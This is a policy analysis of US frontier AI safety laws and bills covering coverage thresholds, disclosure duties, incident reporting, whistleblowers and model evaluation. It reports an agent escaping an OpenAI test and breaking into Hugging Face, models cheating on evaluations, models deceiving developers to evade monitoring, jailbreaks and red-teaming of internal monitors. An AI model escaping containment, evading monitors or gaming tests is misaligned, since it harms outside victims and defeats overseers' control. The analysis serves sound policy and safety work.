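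Raising thresholds makes sense when computing gets cheaper, because more companies can then afford a 10^26 training run, including some far behind the leaders. Critics of SB 1047, a stricter California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, worried about this. Its sponsors responded by limiting coverage to models whose computation also cost at least $100 million.

Better training methods have the opposite effect, because developers can reach the same capability with fewer operations. Suppose the computation needed to match C's model halved every year. After two years, a developer would need only 5 × 10^25 FLOP, half the FRONTIER Act's threshold. It could build an equally capable model without being a frontier developer. It might also spend much less, so lowering the computation threshold alone would not make it a large developer.

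Under the bill, the official must choose thresholds that cover the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, and must consider advances in algorithms. This would sometimes require a lower threshold, which only Congress could enact.

One argument for this restriction is that an official who could lower the thresholds could extend the agency's power to small companies without a vote in Congress. Anthropic's framework instead recommends that an agency review the criteria at least once a year, with procedural and judicial limits on its discretion. An early version of SB 53 would have had California's attorney general report on dangerous smaller developers but left the legislature to decide whether to cover them. Leaving that decision to legislators is more democratic than the EU AI Office's power to designate a model directly, but a legislature may take a year or more to act.

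Newsom had warned in his veto message that small, specialised models could be as dangerous as the expensive ones SB 1047 targeted, or more so. Congress could address that possibility without letting officials lower the general threshold. For example, it could let them designate an individual model as covered after a test revealed a dangerous ability, subject to court review.

Anthropic circulated a draft bill in Congress in October 2026. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) objected that the bill would displace many state safety laws but never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could strengthen the rules.

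### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid much of the argument about FLOP by regulating companies. Their sample definition covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. The figure is illustrative.

Some writers compare AI developers to banks rather than pharmaceutical companies, because developers keep changing their models, the software around them and the safeguards. A pharmaceutical company develops a drug slowly, and what the company does after the drug leaves the factory seldom makes it more dangerous. A bank's products can become risky overnight if its internal controls fail.

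Some dangers don't come from any single model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. It might run hundreds of small models together, none of them above the threshold. Or it might own a capable agent that lacks information about pathogens and a weaker model that contains a great deal of it, and the two would be more dangerous together than apart.

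Regulating the company also makes it less important to decide what counts as a new model. The FRONTIER Act requires a fresh report whenever a developer releases a model with a "substantial modification", and leaves an official to write criteria for that phrase. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that developers instead report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities they have found, and separately before decisions that could greatly increase capability or risk. Reporting would then not depend on whether the developer called the result a new model or an update.

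One objection is that a developer could split its spending among subsidiaries to keep each below $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that so few companies are at the frontier that this tactic would be obvious, and that banking and labour law already have ways of treating related companies as one. The FRONTIER Act also does this by counting affiliates' revenue and spending.

The other objection, that the approach covers too little, is harder to answer. If dangerous abilities spread to cheap models, a law that covers only the biggest spenders will miss many of the companies making those models. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this but argue that the leading companies would still pose special risks. They admit they have no very good answer for everyone else. They favour making critical infrastructure harder to attack, because strict limits on owning powerful models would threaten personal liberty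 and might not work without international cooperation.

Michigan's pending H.B. 4668 is meant to cover cheaper models. It would cover a model that cost over $5 million in computing if its developer spent over $100 million on computing for models in the previous 12 months. CSIS thinks the sponsors had in mind DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that reportedly cost only $6 million, though the experiments leading up to it seem to have cost far more. Spending on those experiments would count toward the $100 million. The bill would not cover a newcomer that copied the method and needed no experiments of its own.

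The FRONTIER Act is a compromise between the two approaches. It covers a company based on a model's computation, but many of the duties concern how the whole company manages risk. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this a sensible intermediate step.

### Do the rules protect incumbents?

Sacks has accused Anthropic of promoting regulation to hold back smaller competitors. In October 2025, he called its approach a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as quoted in Freedom Bunker's admiring profile, *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). A year later he wrote that Anthropic's draft bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He objected particularly to the 10^25 threshold, which he said was about 100 times below the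 leading models.

Some on the left have similar suspicions. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) criticised Trump for saying that AI needed no regulation, but warned against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

The economic argument does not depend on anyone's motives. Much of the cost of compliance is the same for a small company as for a large one. If that fixed cost were $10 million a year, Company A would pay about 0.15% of its average annual revenue, Company B 1.7% and Company C 10%. Company C might reasonably decide to keep its next model below the threshold or sell itself to Company A.

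Supporters reply that the thresholds spare small firms. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that the framework behind Anthropic's draft applies only to developers that train very large models and meet the revenue or spending test. If the bill keeps those conditions, it would not cover the independent developers Sacks says he is worried about. B would have to comply, but it earns $600 million a year from AI and is not a start-up.

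Sacks has a better point when he says "eventually". As computing gets cheaper, training runs of 10^25 operations will become ordinary. Anthropic's framework adjusts its revenue threshold for inflation but not for the growth of the AI industry, so more companies will cross it as AI sales rise. The yearly review that Anthropic recommends could correct this if the agency is willing to stop regulating some companies.

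The FRONTIER Act's tiers are a more direct answer to the charge, because the most demanding requirement applies only to companies like A. Representative Scott Franklin, one of the bill's Republican sponsors, said it focused on a "handful of companies", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). OpenAI has described the right target for regulation in similar terms.

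The conservative newsletter Amuse on X concedes that a garage lab would not need a federally licensed assessor. It argues that the burden would still be uneven, since established companies could keep scarce assessors on retainer while a lab of 12 engineers could not. The example is weak because that lab would not need an IVO. The worry is more serious for a company about to enter the top tier. Once the system is running, that company would have 90 days to hire an IVO, and its larger competitors might already have booked the few available.

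### Open weights and models that stay inside

Revenue tests can miss open-weight developers such as C, because a company that gives its model away may earn little from it, however many people use it. SB 53's revenue condition would exclude C for that reason, while the FRONTIER Act has a revenue threshold low enough to include it. The FRONTIER Act also counts releasing weights as a substantial modification, so C could not quietly publish the weights of a model it had previously offered only through its own service.

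Anyone who downloads C's model can also retrain it to remove its safeguards. SB 1047 would have covered retrained models if the retraining took at least 10^25 FLOP and $10 million. An early version of New York's RAISE Act covered some distilled models, which learn from a stronger model's outputs. Neither provision became law. The EU imposes light transparency duties on companies that retrain models.

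The FRONTIER Act is unclear about these companies. It counts the original training run along with later fine-tuning, so a start-up that slightly adjusted C's model could, on a literal reading, be a frontier developer. If courts counted only the start-up's own work, the start-up would have no duties under the bill even if it had removed every safeguard. Congress could settle this by saying who is responsible for a modified model.

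Models that never leave the company can fall outside other provisions. A company becomes a frontier developer under the FRONTIER Act once it trains a model, but it must publish the report only when it "deploys" the model, meaning it makes the model available to a third party. Large developers would have to send the government confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months. The IVO would also examine internal use at very large developers.

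A developer with no revenue would avoid both of those duties. Suppose a fourth company, D, raises $20 billion from investors, spends all of it on training and sells nothing. D would remain in the lowest tier however powerful its model was, because the higher tiers require revenue as well as spending. As long as it kept the model to itself, it would not have to publish anything about it, though it would still have to report critical safety incidents.

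Anthropic's test would cover D if D spent more than $1 billion in a year, because either revenue or spending is enough. But Anthropic's framework also has gaps. A company's risk reports would have to include internally deployed models only if they are substantially riskier than the ones it offers to customers, and the company would make that judgement first. A system card is due only when a model becomes generally available, so Anthropic could have given Mythos Preview to selected partners without publishing one, although its next risk report would have had to cover the model.

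## Writing a disclosure duty

A law must specify what the developers it covers have to disclose, to whom and by when. American lawmakers have mostly started from California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026 and which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces in full. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) rewrote New York's RAISE Act to match SB 53 more closely. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. It also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but many of its duties begin only in 2028, as Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) explains.

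The FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House bill, borrows heavily from these state laws. The framework Anthropic proposed in June 2026 does too, but would make more of the information public.

| Provision | SB 53 | RAISE Act | SB 315 | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's framework |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Report on internal use | Confidential, normally every 3 months | Same | Same | Same | Part of a public risk report every 6 months |
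| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Who sees redacted material | Company keeps it for 5 years | Same | Same, and the auditor sees it | Commerce Department gets a copy | Independent evaluator |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million per violation per day | Rises with worldwide revenue |
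| New whistleblower protection | Safety staff | None | Safety staff | None | Employees and contractors |

### The safety framework

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish a safety framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including its capability thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights and the risks of internal use. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* says that California and New York require identical frameworks. New York's wording is a little firmer, because a developer must describe "in detail" how it handles each subject. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses California's wording for a requirement that starts in January 2028.

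A developer must therefore have thresholds, but it decides how high to set them. It also breaks the law if it doesn't follow its own framework, which gives it a reason to promise less. If a company promises to pause when its model passes a particular test and then doesn't, a prosecutor can show that it broke its promise. A violation would be much harder to prove if the company had promised only to consider a pause. Many frameworks used such vague wording before any law applied to them, and the threat of a penalty makes it more attractive.

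The company can also change the framework, but all three states require it to publish any significant change, with a justification, within 30 days. A developer could drop a promise to pause development, as Anthropic did in February 2026, and still comply with this rule by publishing the change and its reasons on time.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a Commerce Department official, rather than the company, would set the minimum contents of every framework. The official would have to issue regulations within 180 days of enactment and review them at least once a year. How much this helps would depend on what the regulations require. Requiring every framework to identify its thresholds would only repeat the statute. A rule specifying which test results call for which safeguards would be much stronger, but it could become outdated between reviews.

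Anthropic would let developers decide more of what goes into their frameworks. Each framework would name the corporate officer accountable for carrying it out, and the company would certify its compliance to a government agency every year. This might make executives more careful to keep their companies' commitments, but it would not make those commitments more demanding.

### The system card

Under the state laws, a frontier developer must publish a "transparency report" no later than the day it makes a new or substantially modified model available to others. A system card counts if it contains the required information. Smaller developers need only give the company's website and a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any restrictions. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the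 results, and how far outsiders took part.

No state requires developers to run particular tests or to explain how they ran their tests. Suppose one company reports that its model solved 10% of the hacking tasks the company wrote itself, while another reports that its model solved 50% of a public set. A reader can't tell which model is more dangerous, because the first company's tasks may have been much harder.

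Illinois and the FRONTIER Act would require machine-readable summaries to make developers' claims easier to verify. That would help researchers collect results, but it would not make scores on different tests comparable. Anthropic's proposal is more useful for this purpose because it would require a summary of testing methods. A regulator could also ask all developers to report results from a few common tests alongside their own. The FRONTIER Act would let Commerce prescribe formats for reports, and New York's new oversight office can already add reporting requirements by regulation. Developers might train their models to do well on the common tests, so the regulator would have to keep replacing those tests.

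Restricted releases need different treatment from public ones. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report as soon as it gives outsiders a model to use, unless those outsiders are mainly developing or evaluating the model. The FRONTIER Act would let a developer postpone publication if it released the model under confidentiality obligations for security reasons and gave the Commerce Department the report on time. This would suit a model like Mythos Preview, since details of what it can do might help attackers. But the bill sets no time limit on the delay, so the public might never see the report on a model that stayed restricted.

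### Risk reports and internal use

The three states also require large developers to send officials a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer proposes another reasonable schedule. In California the developer only has to notify the state of its chosen schedule, while New York, Illinois and the FRONTIER Act require the agency to agree.

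Because of the word "any", a company that has assessed nothing during the quarter could argue that it has nothing to summarise. It would still need a framework describing how it assesses internal risks, but the framework might not specify how often it does so.

State law keeps these summaries out of public records. Anthropic's framework would instead require developers to publish a risk report at least every six months. The report would have to reveal enough for a reader to reach a similar conclusion about the level of risk to that of someone who had seen everything the developer knows. That standard would be hard to enforce without an outsider who had seen both the public and full versions, so Anthropic would have an independent evaluator review the report.

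Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that neither SB 53 nor the EU's Code of Practice specifies what a developer should disclose about internal use. They propose a list of questions about models that do "privileged" work inside a company, such as AI research, writing training data, evaluating other models or maintaining important infrastructure. The list covers these models even if customers can also use them, because a model can do more damage with access to the company's training systems than in a customer's chat window.

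The questions cover the models' capabilities, their use, the safeguards and the company's internal rules. For instance, how long do the models normally work without human direction? Has the company tried to make a model fool its monitors? How many employees have access? Charnock and colleagues would give priority to four disclosures that they consider valuable and relatively easy to make:

- which worrying behaviours the company monitors, and how it plans to respond to them;
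- how far the internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models;
- what safeguards apply to the internal models;
- what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and how.

The last question is especially useful because its answer is a number that officials could track over time. If the share fell from 90% to 20% in a year, they would know that people had largely stopped checking how the company trains its next model, even if no incident had occurred.

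Companies would report every 90 days, or sooner if their internal use changed significantly. They would publish a general summary and give sensitive details to regulators or trusted evaluators, because a public description of a company's monitoring could help an attacker or a misbehaving model avoid it. News that one developer had moved much of its computing to internal research might also push its competitors to do the same.

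Companies have already published some of this information. Anthropic disclosed that it used Mythos Preview widely in the later stages of the model's development, and that it tested the model's alignment for 24 hours before giving it to most staff. It also reported that employees were on average four times as productive with the model. OpenAI has described how it monitors its internal coding agents.

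The hardest problem is checking developers' answers. Charnock and colleagues accept that a developer could understate its risks, but think it has little incentive to, because a written record could later prove it wrong. That seems optimistic, since the record only matters if somebody discovers the truth. Outside access has worked better. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have since given METR access to their most capable internal models for a joint assessment.

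### Incident reports

California gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it. New York, Illinois and the FRONTIER Act allow 72 hours, starting when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened. The starting point may matter as much as the length of the deadline, because a company could investigate for weeks before concluding that it had "discovered" anything. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors shortened their deadline over the summer from the 15 days in their June draft, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

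If an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, the three states and the FRONTIER Act require the developer to alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

The states define a critical safety incident in the same four ways:

- somebody gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this causes death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
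- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Under the first definition, if a foreign government stole the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would have to tell the state only if the theft led to an injury. By then, it would be too late to contain the theft. Anthropic's framework would require developers to report any theft of a covered model's weights. The FRONTIER Act would also require them to report unauthorised access without theft.

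### Would OpenAI have had to report the Hugging Face breach?

In July 2026, an agent that had escaped from one of OpenAI's internal tests broke into Hugging Face. The incident shows how much these definitions matter. Suppose at least one of the two models behind the agent was above the 10^26 threshold and nobody was injured.

Only California's law, SB 53, was in force at the time. Its first and third definitions would not apply without an injury, and the second probably would not either. The break-in was an unsupervised cyberattack, which is one of the dangers SB 53 addresses, but it was much too small to meet the threshold for a catastrophic risk, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

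That leaves deception, which OpenAI might have had to report if the agent hid its activity from the company's monitors. If the agent only found an unguarded route to the internet, it may not have deceived anyone. OpenAI could also point to the exception for tests, but that covers only tests designed to elicit deception of the developer, and a test of hacking skill would not obviously qualify. OpenAI would then have to decide whether the episode showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. A careful lawyer could argue either side, and the company would make the first decision itself.

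The result would be the same under New York's and Illinois's laws once they are in force, but the deadline would be shorter. It would also be the same under Anthropic's framework, because that too counts a loss of control only if someone is killed or injured.

The FRONTIER Act would very probably require a report within 72 hours if an agent left its test environment and attacked a stranger. The bill covers any "loss of control" of a frontier model, whether or not anyone is hurt, and such an attack fits the ordinary meaning of those words. But the bill does not define them, so a coding agent that deleted the wrong folder after someone told it to stop might also count, and officials could receive thousands of reports about minor mistakes. Congress could avoid this by listing the events that must be reported, such as a model gaining unauthorised access to another organisation's systems.

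The AI Kill Switch Act, a proposal concerned mainly with shutdown powers, is much narrower. It excludes events inside structured testing and models that the developer does not offer to others. OpenAI could argue that the break-in began inside a test, and Hugging Face could reply that its servers were not part of that test. If the models were not yet available to anyone else, the second exclusion would exempt OpenAI regardless. These exclusions make sense when a model misbehaves in a sealed environment, since the purpose of testing is to find bad behaviour, but they make much less sense once the model has got out.

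None of these reporting rules would require OpenAI to warn Hugging Face. The victim could submit its own report, because the states and the FRONTIER Act all let members of the public do so. But officials must review developers' reports and can ignore those from the public. A victim also may not know which company's model attacked it. Requiring developers to notify the organisations their models have harmed would fix this and let the victims start repairing the damage.

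### Redactions

Some details in these documents would help attackers or competitors. The state laws therefore let a developer remove information when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must say what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the original for five years.

A developer could announce that its model had crossed a capability threshold for cyberattacks, then redact the score, the tasks and the safeguards. Each redaction might be legitimate, but the reader would still learn almost nothing. California also has no routine right to see the redacted material. Its attorney general could presumably demand the unredacted version during an investigation, but would first need some reason to be suspicious.

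The FRONTIER Act would require the developer to send the Commerce Department an unredacted copy, so that an official could check whether the redactions were justified. This is the simplest fix, but the bill would also let developers redact their "risk-prevention mechanisms", and a safety report that leaves out the safeguards is of little use to the public. The bill's provisions on compliance audits also conflict, since one would give the department the full text of anything published with redactions, while another would give it only the redacted audit.

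An office holding unredacted reports from every leading developer would be an obvious target for spies. The bill allows only staff who need to see reports on incidents and internal use to access them, but it has no such rule for the unredacted copies. The only reports it expressly exempts from freedom-of-information requests are those by licensed assessors. Existing trade-secret protection would probably cover much of the rest, though Congress could easily remove the doubt with an express exemption.

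Anthropic would instead rely on the independent evaluator, who would see the full risk report and state publicly whether the redactions were appropriate and whether they hid anything important. This would tell the public more than a copy in a government file, because readers would at least learn if something serious had been left out. A law could require both the evaluator's statement and the government copy.

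### False statements and penalties

SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. The prohibition isn't limited to official documents, so it could apply to an interview or a blog post. New York and Illinois have the same rule.

The FRONTIER Act is narrower, because each of its prohibitions applies to a particular document. The bill would prohibit a developer from knowingly making an inaccurate or misleading statement in the report it publishes with a model. It would also penalise false information in the yearly statement of ownership and contacts that large developers must file. Very large developers would also face penalties for material misrepresentations or omissions in the report they send the government after an IVO's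 assessment. A false claim in a safety framework or an interview would not violate any of these provisions.

The state laws, and the bill's rule on reports published with a model, excuse statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith. This protects developers who make honest mistakes, which are common in a field where the tests are unreliable. But a ban on lying can't make up for weak testing, because a company that runs a standard but poor test and believes the reassuring result has not lied.

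The fines are small for companies of this size. Anthropic took in about $120 million a day during the first nine months of 2026, so California's maximum of $1 million equals roughly 12 minutes of its revenue. New York and Illinois can fine a company up to $3 million for violations after the first. New York originally proposed higher fines, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

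The FRONTIER Act would count each day as a separate violation, so a report that was 30 days late could cost a company up to $30 million. The Future of Privacy Forum suggested that similar wording in the June draft might be more lenient than state law when a company commits several violations on one day. But daily fines are much harder to ignore when a company refuses to publish a document. The bill would also let courts order the company to comply. Anthropic's proposal to tie penalties to worldwide revenue would affect the largest companies most, but it does not include a percentage.

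Another weakness of the state laws is that they impose some duties, including incident reports, on every frontier developer, but their main penalties apply only to large ones. A developer with $400 million in annual revenue could fail to report an incident and face no fine under SB 53. The FRONTIER Act would fine developers of any size.

### Whistleblowers

SB 53 "provides no systematic way to verify compliance", according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). The advocacy group expects enforcement to depend on news reports, tips from employees and the attorney general's suspicions. The tips are probably the most important of these, because employees can compare what their company publishes with what it does.

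California protects whistleblowers fairly well. A developer may not punish a covered employee for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager about a violation, or about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. It also may not use a contract to prevent these disclosures. An employee who sues only has to show that the disclosure probably contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove, to a higher standard, that it would have punished the employee even without the disclosure. A court can order the developer to pay the legal fees of an employee who wins.

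Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give an employee who files a report monthly updates on the investigation. They must share the reports with directors and officers each quarter, but not with any executive the report accuses.

But these rules cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who trains models and notices that the company has skipped a test may not qualify. California's general whistleblower law still protects that engineer, though without the special rules in SB 53. The rules also leave out contractors, whom Anthropic's framework would include.

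Illinois adopted the same narrow definition and internal channel, but not California's special rules on proof and legal fees. New York dropped whistleblower protection from its final law, as MultiState notes, so the state's office will depend heavily on what developers choose to tell it. The June draft of the federal bill protected employees who reported violations of federal AI laws, but the FRONTIER Act as introduced has no such section. Restoring it would cost the government very little and make every other duty in the bill easier to enforce.

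### SB 53's first year

Outsiders cannot easily judge how well California's SB 53 has worked so far, because developers might have published much of what they disclosed in 2026 without it. Those disclosures include Anthropic's risk reports and several companies' accounts of agents that escaped from tests. Anthropic had adopted its risk reports as company policy, and SB 53 defines an incident so narrowly that it may not have required the companies to report the escapes.

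Even strong criticism of a report, such as METR's criticism of Anthropic's August risk report, does not establish a violation. To win a case over that report, the attorney general would have to show that a statement about catastrophic risk was materially false or misleading, and that Anthropic had not made it reasonably and in good faith.

Only the attorney general can sue for civil penalties under SB 53, and the law does not require the office to announce an investigation. Incident reports, internal-use summaries and whistleblowers' reports are exempt from California's public records law. The public therefore has no official way of knowing how many incident reports, if any, the state has received.

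The first official information is due from 1 January 2027, when California's Office of Emergency Services must begin publishing a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must begin doing the same for reports from employees. Both offices will combine the information and remove names, so readers may learn how many incidents there were but not which companies were responsible.

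## Specifying the evaluation

If a law required an "independent evaluation" without defining it, a developer could comply by giving a friendly tester two days with the public version of its chatbot. Legislators can specify which threats the evaluator examines, how much access it gets and what counts as a pass. They shouldn't write the test questions, because these would soon be out of date.

### One evaluation from start to finish

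Imagine that a developer has just trained a model, and officials want to know whether criminals could use it to break into company networks.

The evaluator first has to turn that worry into a testable question. The question should specify the attacker and the target, because "Is the model dangerous?" is too vague. For example, could a criminal with basic computer skills and $10,000 to spend use the model to take over a mid-sized company's network? The evaluator then sets up a cyber range, a simulated corporate network that the model can attack without harming anyone.

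Other threats need other tests, since a model that is excellent at hacking may do poorly on questions about pathogens. Alignment tests measure what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. For example, an evaluator might leave someone else's password where the model can find it and see whether the model uses it.

The evaluator also needs access to the model. With black-box access, it sends prompts and reads the replies, much as a customer would. White-box access adds the model's weights and internal activity, and gray-box access falls between the two. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that evaluators need a version without safeguards to find out the worst a model could do. They also want evaluators to work in secure environments where the developer can't watch, so that it can't train its next model to pass the same tests.

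Next, the evaluator tries to draw out the model's full ability, which specialists call elicitation. A low score may mean that the model is weak or that the evaluator used it badly. Better instructions, suitable tools, more computing time and repeated attempts can all raise the score. If a model breaks into the network on 5% of attempts, an evaluator who tries once will probably see it fail. An attacker who tries 50 times has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts are independent. The evaluator should allow roughly as many attempts as the attacker could make.

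Scores can also be too high. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. A model may seem to complete a difficult task when it has exploited a flaw in the test, so someone has to check the transcripts before trusting the score.

The evaluator switches the safeguards back on once it knows what the model can do, then tries to get past them. One useful measure is how long skilled testers need to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules. That time rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, a roughly 40-fold improvement, according to the British government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. But several hours is not long for a determined criminal, and UK AISI still found a way past the safeguards of every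 system it tested.

The evaluator must then judge how much risk remains. It knows what the model can do without safeguards and how hard the safeguards are to defeat. It also has to estimate how many people would try to defeat them, how much damage those people could do, and how much of that damage they could already do with other tools. Nobody can turn these estimates into a precise probability. An honest evaluator will say which assumptions matter most, for example the assumption that nobody steals the weights.

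Finally, the evaluator writes a report. A finding of "no evidence of danger" means little unless readers know which version the evaluator tested, for how long and with what access. The FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House bill, would require an IVO to describe any material limit on its access and to send its report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not ask for changes before officials saw it.

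Reports also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues suggest that each finding should include the conditions it depends on, and lapse when they change. A finding about our imaginary model might lapse if the developer gave the model new tools or relaxed a classifier.

### Testing a model and auditing a company

Even a perfect test of one model could mislead officials about the company that built it. The company might be running a stronger model internally, or it might have ignored earlier alarming results. An audit covers the whole company, including how it makes decisions and uses its computing power. Computing records are especially useful because a large gap in them could reveal an undisclosed training run.

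METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is an early example of assessing companies. It examined the risk from misaligned AI agents working inside four leading developers.

The IVO assessments in the FRONTIER Act are mainly audits too, and cover a developer's governance, monitoring and safeguards as well as its framework. The bill gives an IVO access to the developer's systems but does not expressly require it to test any model itself. The IVO would have to propose its own methods when it applied for a licence, and the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements. Unless those requirements included testing, an IVO could rely heavily on the developer's own results.

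Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how far people can rely on an audit. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Length | Access | What it can find | What it can miss | Rough cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, with the option of turning off safeguards; some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safeguards | Abilities that are hard to draw out; undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
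| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Gray-box access; training logs, computing records and staff interviews | Carelessness; cherry-picked results; staff not following policy | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; hidden training runs | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion | Several million dollars a year |
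| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several audit teams, unannounced inspections and checks on hardware | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new ways of evading checks | Several million dollars a year |

The levels measure confidence, not safety. A high-level audit could conclude with great confidence that a company's safeguards were terrible.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. A company that spends billions of dollars on AI can easily afford either. The higher levels also face technical obstacles. In January 2026 they estimated that AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, if serious investment began soon.

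Legislators could use the levels to avoid promising more than an evaluation can show. A three-week AAL-1 test is a reasonable way to look for obvious dangers in a new model, but it cannot prove that a company has no secret projects, because the auditor at that level takes most of what the company says on trust.

### European duties and American invitations

The EU's Code of Practice requires far more of developers than the American reviews do, at least on paper. Its safety and security chapter covers four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation of people. Signatories must evaluate their models for each risk and try to match the elicitation skills of realistic attackers. They must also give evaluators suitable access, including to model versions with few safeguards.

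The Code normally requires independent outside evaluators as well. A signatory can skip them if its model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it cannot find qualified evaluators. The requirement is in the Code, which companies can decline to sign. This may explain why Commissioner Virkkunen said that companies must use external experts while CSIS found no such mandate in the AI Act.

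The June 2026 executive order is narrower because its benchmark covers only cyber abilities. A model that was dangerous only because of its knowledge of biology would not qualify for review. The unpublished framework that companies accepted in August may go further.

| | EU Code of Practice | Executive order, June 2026 | Testing framework, August 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scope | Four kinds of risk | Cyber abilities | Not public |
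| Who tests | The developer and, normally, outside evaluators | The government | The government |
| Time | Enough for each evaluation, with no single review window | Up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model | Not public |
| Who sees the results | The EU AI Office, with public summaries where necessary | The government | The government; any wider sharing is not public |

Thirty days is long enough for an AAL-1 evaluation but not for an AAL-2 evaluation, which takes months. It is also a maximum, so a developer could offer as little as a week.

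It is hard to justify keeping the whole August framework secret. The government could reveal how many days its testers get, which risks they examine and whether they see a model without safeguards, even if the test questions and detailed results stayed secret. Without those facts, Congress can't tell whether the voluntary review is thorough enough to make a law unnecessary.

### The pass mark

Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO would assess whether a company had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines these as safeguards good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and probability of both.

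The most natural way to apply this is to compare expected values. Suppose a model would bring $50 billion in benefits but might cause a catastrophe costing $5 trillion, counting deaths as well as property. The model passes if the chance of catastrophe is below 1%. At 0.5%, the expected damage is $25 billion, and at 2%, it is $100 billion. No current evaluation can reliably distinguish 0.5% from 2%, so two competent IVOs could reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence.

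The permitted risk also grows with the benefits. If the next model would bring $200 billion of benefits, it could pass with an almost 4% chance of causing a $5 trillion catastrophe. Few people would knowingly accept that risk from a single product, particularly if they never used it.

The definition also does not clearly require a company to add a cheap safeguard once its model has passed. In the example, a $10 million safeguard that cut the risk from 0.5% to 0.1% would prevent $20 billion of expected damage. An IVO could recommend the safeguard, but the model would meet the standard without it.

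Someone also has to estimate the model's benefits. The developer knows most about them but wants the estimate to be high, while an IVO's staff are likely to be experts in security or AI, not in economic forecasting. The bill doesn't say whether to count all of a model's benefits or only its improvement over models that people can already use. The difference could be enormous, since a slightly better version of an existing chatbot adds little even if hundreds of millions of people use it.

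Still, benefits are worth considering. A simple ban on models that can find serious software flaws would have kept Mythos Preview from the organisations that used it to fix their software. Under a benefit test, an IVO could approve a restricted release that kept most of the benefit and removed much of the risk.

The main alternative is a fixed capability threshold, based on whether a model can do a particular dangerous thing. OpenAI uses two levels, "High" and "Critical". Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that both models reached Critical for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical risks. GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model OpenAI released that reached High for AI self-improvement.

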